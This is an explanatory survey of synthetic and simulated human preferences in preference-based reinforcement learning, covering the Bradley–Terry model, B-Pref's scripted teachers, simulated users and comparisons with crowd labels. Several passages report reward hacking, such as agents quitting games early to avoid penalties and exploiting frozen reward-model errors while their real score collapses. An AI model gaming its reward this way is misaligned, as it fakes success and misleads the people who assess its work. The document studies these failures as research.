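# Synthetic and simulated human preferences as substitutes for human feedback in training agents

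## How preference feedback trains an agent, and what can stand in for the person

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, a game player or a chatbot, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the outcome into a number, and training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that it collects more reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer can reward something measurable that usually goes along with a clean table, but agents are good at scoring well on such a measure without doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions several cases, including an agent that quit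 a game early to avoid negative rewards.

Preference feedback replaces the reward formula with comparisons. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the training algorithm fits a reward to many such choices. Two groups independently introduced the idea in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. The newer term, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually also covers ratings, corrections and written comments.

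Collecting preferences from people is slow and expensive. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that most research on preference-based methods therefore uses labels that no person gave. A preference label records that one of two behaviours was better, or that they were equally good. A synthetic preference is such a label produced by a rule, a formula or a model.

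### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, set out the loop that much later work follows. It has three processes, which run at the same time and feed one another:

1. The agent acts in its environment. A reward model, which is a neural network that gives behaviour a numerical score, supplies the reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to get more of it.
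2. A program cuts short stretches out of the agent's recent behaviour, called trajectory segments, and shows them to a judge in pairs. The judge can prefer either segment, call them equal, or decline to compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the judge's answers. The new scores go back to the first process.

At the start, the reward model is untrained and the agent's behaviour is close to random, so the judge's first labels compare poor attempts. As the policy improves, the judge sees better attempts and the labels draw finer distinctions. A policy trained for long against a fixed reward model can also find behaviour that scores well only because of errors in the model, and fresh labels guard against this.

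An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than any person can score, so the judge labels a small sample and the reward model scores the rest. To make good use of the judge's time, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked the judge about the pairs on which those models disagreed most, a method they called crude.

With language models, the two behaviours are two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. In the standard method, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, training then maximises the score minus a penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. The penalty keeps the language model producing the kinds of answer that the reward model can still score accurately.

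### From comparisons to scores

A judge supplies choices and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the reward model's total scores for two segments. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the first segment scores 1 point higher, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 points gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

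Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the judge chose the first segment, the reverse if the judge chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The loss omits pairs that the judge declined to compare. The earlier pair with the 1-point lead adds 0.31 to the loss if the judge agrees with the model and 1.31 if the judge picks the other segment. Training changes the two scores much more in the second case, so surprising answers have a larger effect on the reward model.

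People also make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The plain formula doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of a "wrong" choice approaches zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and keeps one careless answer from badly distorting the fit.

The formula assumes that a single score lies behind all the choices. Lambert lists reasons to doubt this in *Lecture 8* of a course on the method: people's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the question is put, and can be circular when the options are complex. No set of scores can reproduce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Labels that a program computes from a score avoid these problems because they satisfy the assumption by construction. Synthetic labels may therefore be easier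 for a reward model to fit than human ones, so good results on them may overstate how well an algorithm would do with human labels.

Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a separate reward model. It computes each answer's score from the policy itself, and the score is higher the more probable the policy has made that answer relative to the model from which training started. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, with no reinforcement learning stage. A person or a substitute must still supply the preference labels.

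### Judging the agent and talking to it

Training a simulated robot with preference feedback requires a person only to judge its behavior, while training a chatbot also requires someone to write the messages it answers. A substitute can do either job.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) separates the user simulator from the source of reward. The simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation, is part of the environment because it determines what happens next, given the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply. Separate language models then score the finished conversation, and those scores are the reward. These judges are given the user's goal, but the assistant has to find it out during the conversation, as it would with a real person.

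A bad judge rewards the wrong behaviour, while a bad simulated user puts the agent in the wrong situations, which even a perfect judge cannot fix. For example, if the simulated user always states every requirement in its first message, the agent never has a conversation in which asking a question would help, so it has no chance to learn to ask.

Some systems recombine the jobs of talking to the agent and grading it. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator that writes private reasoning before each message, and its training method uses both the reasoning and the next message as feedback on how well the agent met the user's needs. This gives the agent far more feedback than one score at the end, but a simulator that misrepresents the user distorts both the conversation and the grading.

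### Kinds of substitute, from simple to complex

The simplest substitute is a known reward. Many benchmark tasks come with a score, such as the points in a video game. The experimenter hides the score from the agent and has a program answer each comparison by picking the segment that earned more. This program is called a scripted teacher, or often an oracle if it never errs. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that its use is confined to research, because a task with a known reward has no practical need for preference labels.

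Where there is no true score, a designer can write a rule that chooses the preferred output from measured features. One example in Lambert's lecture is to ask a language model to describe the ocean in all lowercase, ask again without the lowercase instruction, and prefer the first answer. A few lines of code can check whether that answer is in lowercase. For a trading agent, the features might be how much returns fluctuate and how far a portfolio falls from its peak. The lowercase rule matches the instruction exactly, but a limit on losses is the designer's guess at what investors care about, so the accuracy of the label depends on that guess.

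A choice model adds human weaknesses to a score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, start from the oracle and give it faults. Their teacher prefers segment $i$ to segment $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (G_i - G_j)}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a segment $H$ steps long. The constant $\beta$ sets how rational the teacher is. At zero it picks at random, at 1 the formula has the Bradley–Terry form, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the oracle returns. The constant $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted when it is below 1: at 0.9, the first step of a ten-step segment counts for only 39% as much as the last. Further settings make the teacher skip a pair when neither segment earns enough reward, call a tie when the totals are close, and flip a fixed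 share of its answers by mistake. Lee and colleagues switch on one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and they concede that no single fault may be an exact model of a human. Other choice models start from psychology, for instance from the finding that losses weigh more than gains.

Unlike these programs, a language model can read an essay, so it can judge behaviour for which nobody has a formula. It receives the two answers with written instructions, usually a list of principles or a scoring guide, and picks the better answer or scores each one. The person only writes the instructions. How the model interprets them depends on its own training, which is much harder to inspect than a threshold or a discount factor.

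The last substitute is a language model that plays a person. Developers usually build one by prompting an ordinary chat model with a role and a goal. Suh and colleagues note that such models tend to be too cooperative and too tidy, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. The alternative is to train a model on real users' messages, if these have been collected. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, orders simulated users from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague, emotional ones with a personality. The rewards become more elaborate in the same order, from a single success signal to dedicated reward models.

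Complexity in this sense has little to do with accuracy, because a simulator that can represent more of what people do can also misrepresent more of it.

### Why researchers use them

The most obvious reason to replace human feedback is money. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a preference label at between $1 and more than $10 from a person, and under one cent from a language model. According to the lecture, a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and supplier work out what they want.

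Speed matters almost as much, because a scripted teacher answers at once and a researcher can try many versions of an algorithm in the time a labelling team would need for one. The comparison is also fairer, because the same teacher judges every version. This is hard to arrange with real users, since recruiting them for each evaluation is costly and the result is difficult to repeat, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. Researchers can also use a known reward both to label the agent's behaviour and to grade the finished agent.

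Then there is safety. Early in training an assistant may give bad advice, and a simulated user cannot come to harm by following it.

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe synthetic feedback as "always reliable, consistent and fast", partly as a warning. Human judges tire, get distracted, misunderstand the task, answer late and disagree with one another, and an algorithm that has only received synthetic feedback of this kind has not been exposed to those problems. Lambert's textbook says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from language models have little noise but more bias. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but a bias shared by every label does not, so a reward model trained on a million cheap synthetic labels can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

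### Three senses of fidelity

Whether a substitute is faithful to the people it replaces depends on what has to match.

The program may give the same labels as people. This is the easiest thing to check, by showing both the same pairs and counting how often they agree. Perfect agreement is out of reach because people disagree with each other, and one person may answer the same question differently on another day.

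A stand-in may behave the same way as the person, which is the natural requirement for a simulated user. Zhou and colleagues apply this requirement to both populations and individuals. Simulated users as a group should show the patterns of real users, for example in how they reveal requirements and when they decide that work is finished. Each simulated user should also keep the goal, constraints and manner of the particular person it represents. A simulation can match the group without matching the individuals, since averages hide their differences. Simulated replies to a new agent also can't be checked line by line against an existing transcript, because the agent will do different things and a real user would have responded to them differently. Fluency is a poor guide as well, since a simulated user may sound natural while approving broken work.

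The substitute may instead yield an equally good agent. Suh and colleagues define a simulator's quality by how well an assistant trained on it performs with real humans. A downstream test in this sense involves training an agent on the substitute and then testing the agent with people. Zhou and colleagues use "downstream" more narrowly, to mean whether simulated conversations rank existing agents in the right order.

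A substitute for human feedback can agree with people's labels or behave like real users and still train a poor policy. Metcalf and colleagues therefore ask separately whether labels agree and whether the resulting policies perform alike. For example, a labeller that agrees with people on 95% of pairs but always prefers the longer answer on the other 5% can still train a policy to give needlessly long answers. A labeller whose disagreements fall at random on near-ties could agree with people less often and do no lasting damage. Similarly, a simulator that copies real users exactly could provide poor training if those users seldom complain when something is wrong. *MIMESIS* therefore calls for simulated users that both resemble real ones and give the agent something useful to learn from.

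For someone who wants to deploy the agent, the downstream test is the most informative of these checks and the most expensive. It requires real people to evaluate the trained agent, and a strict test of "equally good" also requires a second agent trained on the human feedback that the substitute was meant to replace. A cheaper design compares the agent with its untrained starting point or with an agent trained on a different substitute. This can show that one substitute is better than another, but not how far either falls short of real people.

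## Labels computed from a known score: Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used labels computed from a known reward as a benchmark for their human labellers. On tasks with a built-in reward, they trained some agents on comparisons made by people, others on comparisons made by a program that could read the reward, and others directly on the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They then scored every agent by the built-in reward.

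### People, a program and the true reward

The program labels the clip that earned more reward as the preferred one. In Atari games, often neither clip earns any points, and the program labels the pair a tie.

Most of the human labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task, watched clips one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over each answer. Their instructions closely followed the reward. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height to break ties. The contractors were therefore estimating by eye a quantity that the program could compute exactly, which is a narrower task than saying what they would like a robot to do.

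Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that could have revealed the reward to the agent other than through the labels. They blacked out the on-screen score and hid the end of each game, since an ending reveals that something went wrong. In most tasks they replaced the ending with a penalty, so the synthetic labels were computed from a slightly modified version of the original reward.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 synthetic labels, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in every task. With 1,400 they did slightly better than it, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on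 the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. For that task, contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less.

On seven Atari games, the contractors gave 5,500 labels per game. These usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which makes a human label about 60% as effective as a synthetic one in those cases. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the gap came from labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

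In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat even the one trained on the true reward.

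Every human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic and ordinary results average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, so I would not rely on the result for any one game. The overall pattern across 15 tasks, with human labels usually a little less efficient, is more reliable.

### Reward pits

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found a wider gap between human and synthetic labels. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 preference labels per game. Across nine games, human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. Human labels did about as well in most of the other games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human condition again had one run per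 game, while the synthetic condition had three. It also had a handicap unrelated to judgement, because people labelled new clips only about every six hours. The program labelled clips after each round of training, about twelve times as often.

The advantage of human labels over synthetic ones in Enduro disappeared with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues' agent had scored roughly zero with synthetic labels, but the new algorithm reached about 1,600 with synthetic labels and no demonstrations. The contractors' labels in 2017 had apparently compensated for the first algorithm's poor exploration.

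An agent trained on human labels may perform badly for four reasons: the reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may not maximise the learned reward, the labellers may make mistakes, or they may want something other than a high score. Synthetic labels rule out the last two, so comparing agents trained on synthetic and human labels helps to identify the cause. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that human labellers make mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. They then flipped synthetic labels at set rates and found that this much error did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

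The rest of the gap came from what the annotators were trying to teach. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with many ways to die, the agent became passive because the annotators penalized deaths, which the game's score does not do.

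Ibarz and colleagues expected human annotators to give useful labels in games that need exploration, because a person can reward a promising attempt before it earns any points. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but their labels created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

Suppose annotators prefer clips in which the character walks towards a ladder. The reward model learns to reward the approach, and the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by stepping back and approaching again. Climbing the ladder would earn real points, but no clip has shown it yet, so the model hasn't learned to reward it. Although each label was sensible, the agent gets more of the learned reward by staying near the ladder than by leaving. The program avoids this particular trap because it gives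 no credit for the approach, but it can only label clips as ties until the agent happens to score points. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents with synthetic labels and no demonstrations made no progress.

Even error-free labels have limits. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model that had trained a successful agent and used it to train a new agent, the new agent learned to exploit the model's errors in three games, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. A comparison also shows which clip is better but not by how much, so a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent trained on synthetic labels and demonstrations never learned to come up for air and scored about 500, against 12,400 for one trained on the true score and the same demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues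 attribute this partly to the hidden game endings and partly to labels that didn't show how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few sunk enemies.

### Six scripted teachers

By 2021, researchers routinely tested new algorithms against a program that never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, and their B-Pref benchmark has six scripted teachers, one perfect and five with one fault each. $S_1$ and $S_2$ denote the total true reward of two segments, each $H$ steps long.

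- The perfect teacher prefers segment 1 if $S_1 > S_2$ and segment 2 otherwise.
- The noisy teacher draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rationality constant $\beta$ at 1.
- The myopic teacher compares the weighted totals $\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ and makes no random errors.
- The skipping teacher gives no label if $\max(S_1, S_2) < \delta$, and otherwise answers perfectly.
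- The equal-marking teacher calls a tie if $|S_1 - S_2| < \delta$, and otherwise answers perfectly.
- The mistaken teacher works out the perfect label and flips it with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$.

The threshold $\delta$ moves with the agent. Lee and colleagues set it to

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of a full episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average reward per episode. In words, $\delta$ is a tenth of what the agent now earns, on average, in a stretch as long as one segment.

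Suppose segments A and B each last ten steps. Segment A earns 1 point in each of its first five steps and nothing afterwards, for a total of 5. Segment B earns nothing in its first five steps and 0.8 points in each of its last five, for a total of 4. If the current policy averages 2 points per step, $\delta$ is 2.

| Teacher | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 is more than 4 | A |
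| Noisy | 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 | A with probability 73%, otherwise B |
| Myopic | weighted totals of 2.42 for A and 3.28 for B | B |
| Skipping | the better total, 5, is above 2 | A |
| Equal-marking | the difference, 1, is below 2 | Tie |
| Mistaken | perfect label, flipped one time in ten | A with probability 90%, otherwise B |

Two of these answers depend on the stage of training. Early on, when the policy averages 0.5 points per step, $\delta$ is 0.5 and the equal-marking teacher prefers A. Once the policy averages 6 points per step, $\delta$ is 6 and the skipping teacher discards the pair, because neither segment is worth comparing by then.

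The noisy and mistaken teachers both give wrong answers at random, but the noisy teacher errs mostly when the totals are close. When one segment leads by 5 points, it picks the worse one less than 1% of the time, while the mistaken teacher errs one time in ten however obvious the answer is. The noisy teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, it would almost never choose B. Lee and colleagues scaled $\delta$ to each task for this reason, but they kept $\beta$ at 1 in every task, so their noisy teacher makes more errors in some tasks than in others.

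### What each fault cost

Lee and colleagues tested the teachers with two algorithms on four tasks, two with walking robots and two with robot arms, and ran each combination ten times. PrefPPO was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before labeling begins and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most tasks. Both algorithms did well with the perfect, skipping and equal-marking teachers but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones.

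*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning from faulty labels, reports results for PEBBLE with five of the six teachers. The noisy teacher was not tested. The first two columns show the average reward per episode, and the last two the percentage of successful attempts.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
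| Equal-marking | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 10% flipped | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistaken, 30% flipped | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

With 30% of labels flipped, PEBBLE nearly stopped working on three of the four tasks, even though Cheng and colleagues supplied at least twice as many labels as they did with the more accurate teachers. Flipping 10% did much less damage, at least on the two tasks with figures. A short-sighted teacher reduced performance somewhat on Walker and had almost no effect on the other tasks.

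Surprisingly, two of the faulty teachers beat the perfect one. Lee and colleagues saw the same thing on Quadruped. A plausible reason is that the perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two segments are practically the same, which trains the reward model to score them differently, while a tie trains it to give them similar scores. However, the differences on Quadruped and Hammer are small compared with the variation between runs. With the perfect teacher, the success rate on Hammer had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, which is larger than the average success rate.

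Lee and colleagues also tried to account for mistakes by assuming that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this barely helped. Cheng and colleagues had more success by discarding labels that disagree too strongly with the reward model's predictions and reversing those that disagree most. With 30% of labels flipped, this filter raised the result on Button Press from 22% to 65%, but on Walker only from 431 to 457. When they also trained the reward model during the exploration stage, before any labels arrived, the results rose to 80% and 741. I think a label from the mistaken teacher that contradicts a well-trained reward model is probably an error, but a person's label that does so may reflect a real preference that the model has not learned yet, and the filter would remove it.

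### Scripted labels in 2026

Researchers still compute labels from known scores, and some now simulate a whole population of users this way. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider devices such as powered exoskeletons, for which validating a separate policy for every user would be a heavy burden, while a single policy would neglect minority preferences. They sort users into a few groups and train one policy per group.

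They tested it on 30 scripted users and four simulated robots. A program first rates each 50-step segment from 0 to 1 on three features. For two of the robots these are stable posture, consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. For the other two they are energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. Each user $i$ has three weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and the user's score for a segment $\tau$ is the weighted average of its features:

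$$s_i(\tau) = w_i \cdot \phi(\tau).$$

The user labels each segment on its own, as good if its score is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. Suppose a segment has features 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. A user with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores it at 0.73 and calls it good, while a user with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 scores it at 0.31 and calls it bad. Each label is correct under that user's weights, and a single hidden reward cannot produce this kind of disagreement.

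Kim and colleagues then add noise adapted from B-Pref. For every label, the program picks one of the five faults at random and applies it. The milder setting alters 16% of the labels and the harsher one 28%. Some faults work differently here than in B-Pref. Skipping, for example, drops a label at random, regardless of how good the segment was. The noisy teacher can also be much less reliable at the same setting. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.5, so the gap that enters the formula is at most 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1, even a flawless segment is labeled "good" only 62% of the time, whereas in B-Pref that setting could mean an almost reliable teacher.

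With 50 or 100 labels per user, three or five group policies served both the average user and the worst-off 30% better than one shared policy or 30 individual ones. This pattern largely held despite the noise. Kim and colleagues scored each policy for each user with the same weights and features that had produced the labels. The result is good evidence that grouping helps when users' tastes are different mixtures of three known features. Real users may care about other things, such as how a movement feels, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

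In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) try to learn a reward from as few preference labels as possible. Their method tracks the reward model's uncertainty and selects the pair of segments whose label should be most informative. The main experiments cover 12 simulated control tasks with a budget of 60 labels each. A program computes each segment's true total reward and samples the label using the Bradley–Terry formula, as B-Pref's noisy teacher does.

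The reward model predicts labels with the same formula the program uses to generate them, so its assumptions about the labeller are exactly right. Zhou and Biyik judge the model by the probability it gives to further labels from that program. On this measure their method matched or beat four other methods, and it trained about five times faster than a set of separately trained reward models. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward, and the methods differed little. An appendix repeats the reward learning with crowd workers' labels, which no method predicted well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in what the workers wanted, which their method cannot represent because it is designed for a single annotator.

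### Does the teacher assume what it should replace?

Preference learning is meant for tasks where nobody can write a reward function, but every simulated teacher in this section requires one, so the procedure is circular as a way of building a useful agent.

Lee and colleagues reply that the simulated teacher is meant for testing algorithms. Researchers can easily measure how well an agent satisfies a known reward, but they can't do this for a real person because they have no access to the reward in that person's head. Synthetic labels also make large experiments more practical. Christiano and colleagues used them to find out which parts of their method mattered. Testing one change on seven games, three times each, took about 115,000 labels, which would have taken their contractors more than 100 hours to provide. One such test showed that labels collected only at the start of training can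 produce a Pong player that avoids losing points but never tries to score, and so plays endless rallies.

I think this reply is right for questions about the algorithm itself, such as whether it can recover a reward from a few hundred comparisons, or whether it fails when some of them are wrong. An algorithm that can't cope with 10% of labels flipped at random is unlikely to work with labels from people.

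Success on these tasks is a weaker reason to expect success with people. Somebody managed to write down a reward for each of them, so they may be easier to learn than the tasks that preference learning is for. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 of their own labels in under an hour, and the evidence that it worked is a video. Grading by the score also assumes that the score is the goal. The annotators who marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge look like bad teachers because the game does not punish dying, but someone who wanted a careful player might have considered them good ones.

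Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between B-Pref's scripted noise and real human noise needs more study. They saw some of this difference when they asked five students with no background in robotics to judge backflips. The students disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs, about four times the error rate of B-Pref's mistaken teacher.

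## Scripted labels compared with the judgements of real people

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple made a much larger comparison than the one with five students judging backflips, using 2,033 people from 46 countries. They tested whether a crowd's labels would have led to the same results as the kind of synthetic labels most research uses, which are computed without error from a known reward.

### A crowd of 2,033 against a script

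The agent was a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the built-in reward, on scripted labels and on the crowd's labels. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps. The policies that learned from preferences received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the last at step 190,000.

Fifty people judged each pair of clips. They read a description of the task and then chose the first clip, the second clip, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. Each round used 200 pairs so that at least 100 would remain after discarding those that most people couldn't judge. The crowd gave about 280,000 judgements in total. Metcalf and colleagues drew ten random samples of 100 labels from each round and trained separately on each sample, whereas the human results of Christiano and colleagues came from single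 runs.

The first round allows the cleanest comparison because the policies were still identical and the crowd and the script judged the same clips. In later rounds, each policy produced its own clips. This table gives each score as a fraction of what a policy trained directly on the built-in reward earned at the same stage.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label from crowd and script, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
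| Score after the first round, crowd labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after the first round, scripted labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average score up to step 190,000, crowd labels | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Average score up to step 190,000, scripted labels | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average score after step 190,000, crowd labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average score after step 190,000, scripted labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

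After one round, the crowd's labels produced better policies than the scripted labels, but over all ten rounds the two did about equally well. The policies trained on scripted labels then did better, especially at standing.

Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd did better at first because people were willing to call a tie. The script called a tie only if two clips earned exactly the same reward, which never happened in the first round. Ties may have helped in the same way in B-Pref, where the simulated teacher that marked some pairs as equal sometimes beat the perfect one.

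They attribute the later gap to people struggling to choose once both clips look close to the target behaviour. The votes only partly support this, because people should have agreed less if the clips had simply become harder to tell apart. Instead, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

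Alternatively, the crowd may have shared a standard that differed from the built-in reward. The robot that learned to walk from the crowd's labels was running, with both feet off the ground at once, and the crowd had evidently not marked this down enough to prevent it. The scores can't show whether this happened, because they come from the same reward that produced the scripted labels. They show only that the crowd's labels were worse for teaching that reward. To find out whether people would also have been less happy with the resulting robots, researchers would have had to show them the finished policies.

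Metcalf and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels on which the crowd agreed most. After one round, a random selection of 100 labels scored 0.87 on walking, against 0.56 for the 100 with the highest agreement and 0.49 for the 100 with the lowest. The random selection also did best on standing, and did about as well as the high-agreement labels on running. This is possibly because the pairs everybody agrees on are mostly easy ones, which give the reward model little information about the rest.

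### How different labels can train similar policies

On the running task, the crowd and the script gave the same label to only 58% of the first-round pairs, yet the policies trained on their labels scored 1.01 and 0.96. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that strong agreement on labels is not necessary for similar performance.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the comparison treats ties. The script never labelled a pair as a tie, so every tie from the crowd counts as a disagreement. Suppose people call 25 of 100 pairs equal and agree with the script on 58 of the other 75. The overall match is 58%, but it is 77% on the pairs where people had a preference. A tie also does less harm than a reversed label, since it only pulls the two scores together.

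An agreement rate also counts every mistake equally, whatever its size. If a reward model ranks a clip worth 40 points above one worth 41, the policy loses about a point. It loses far more if the model ranks a clip worth 5 points above one worth 40.

The running result may also reflect how easy it was to match the policy trained on the built-in reward. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, and the policies had trained for only 20,000 steps since the first labels, so that policy had probably learned little.

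Rising agreement did not guarantee a good policy either. On standing, agreement between the crowd and the script rose slightly in the last rounds, just before the scores moved furthest apart. First-round agreement also predicted the final results poorly. It was lowest on running, but the crowd's labels ended up furthest behind on standing. Agreement rates were still somewhat informative, since standing had the lowest agreement over the whole of training.

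Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using scripted labels to develop algorithms and test their parts. That seems reasonable for the stage of training at which scripted and human labels led to similar progress. Scripted labels are less reliable for predicting how good an agent will be once it has finished training with people.

### The robot in the maze

Agreement rates reveal little about what people see that a script misses. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) give some examples in *Preference Transformer*. They labelled pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots themselves, using between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task. They compared their labels with those of a script that added up the reward in each clip, and found disagreement rates that they call "quite high" on every task.

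In one task, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. People took the robot's heading into account, but the scripted labels did not reflect it. In another comparison from the maze, the script ranked the robot closer to the goal higher, even though it had flipped over. People chose the one that was further away but still on its feet.

However, the labellers were following written instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to it than the other robot. The disagreement is therefore partly between two descriptions of the task, the written instructions and the reward formula. It still shows that a short instruction can cover something the formula left out, and that people can apply it by watching a video.

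A standard reward model scores each moment on its own and gives every moment equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubted that people judge this way, since they remember what happened earlier and react strongly to a few striking moments. Their model therefore gives a clip the score

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ at step $t$ depends on everything in the clip up to that point, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. In the maze, the learned weights jumped when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

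The Preference Transformer paper compared its model with a standard reward model and with one that uses earlier steps but weights them equally. These are the average scores on four sets of recordings of hopping and walking robots, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100.

| Source of labels | Standard model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
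| People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |

Testing only with scripted labels would have favoured the model with memory, which came a distant second to Preference Transformer with human labels. But this reversal depends on a single set of recordings, on which Preference Transformer averaged 39 with scripted labels and the model with memory averaged 86, with standard deviations of about 30 and 40 points respectively. Averaged over the other three sets, Preference Transformer was ahead with both kinds of labels. On those three sets, the standard model lost about 15 points when human labels replaced scripted ones, while the other two models lost 4 or 5. The standard model's loss came from just one of the sets.

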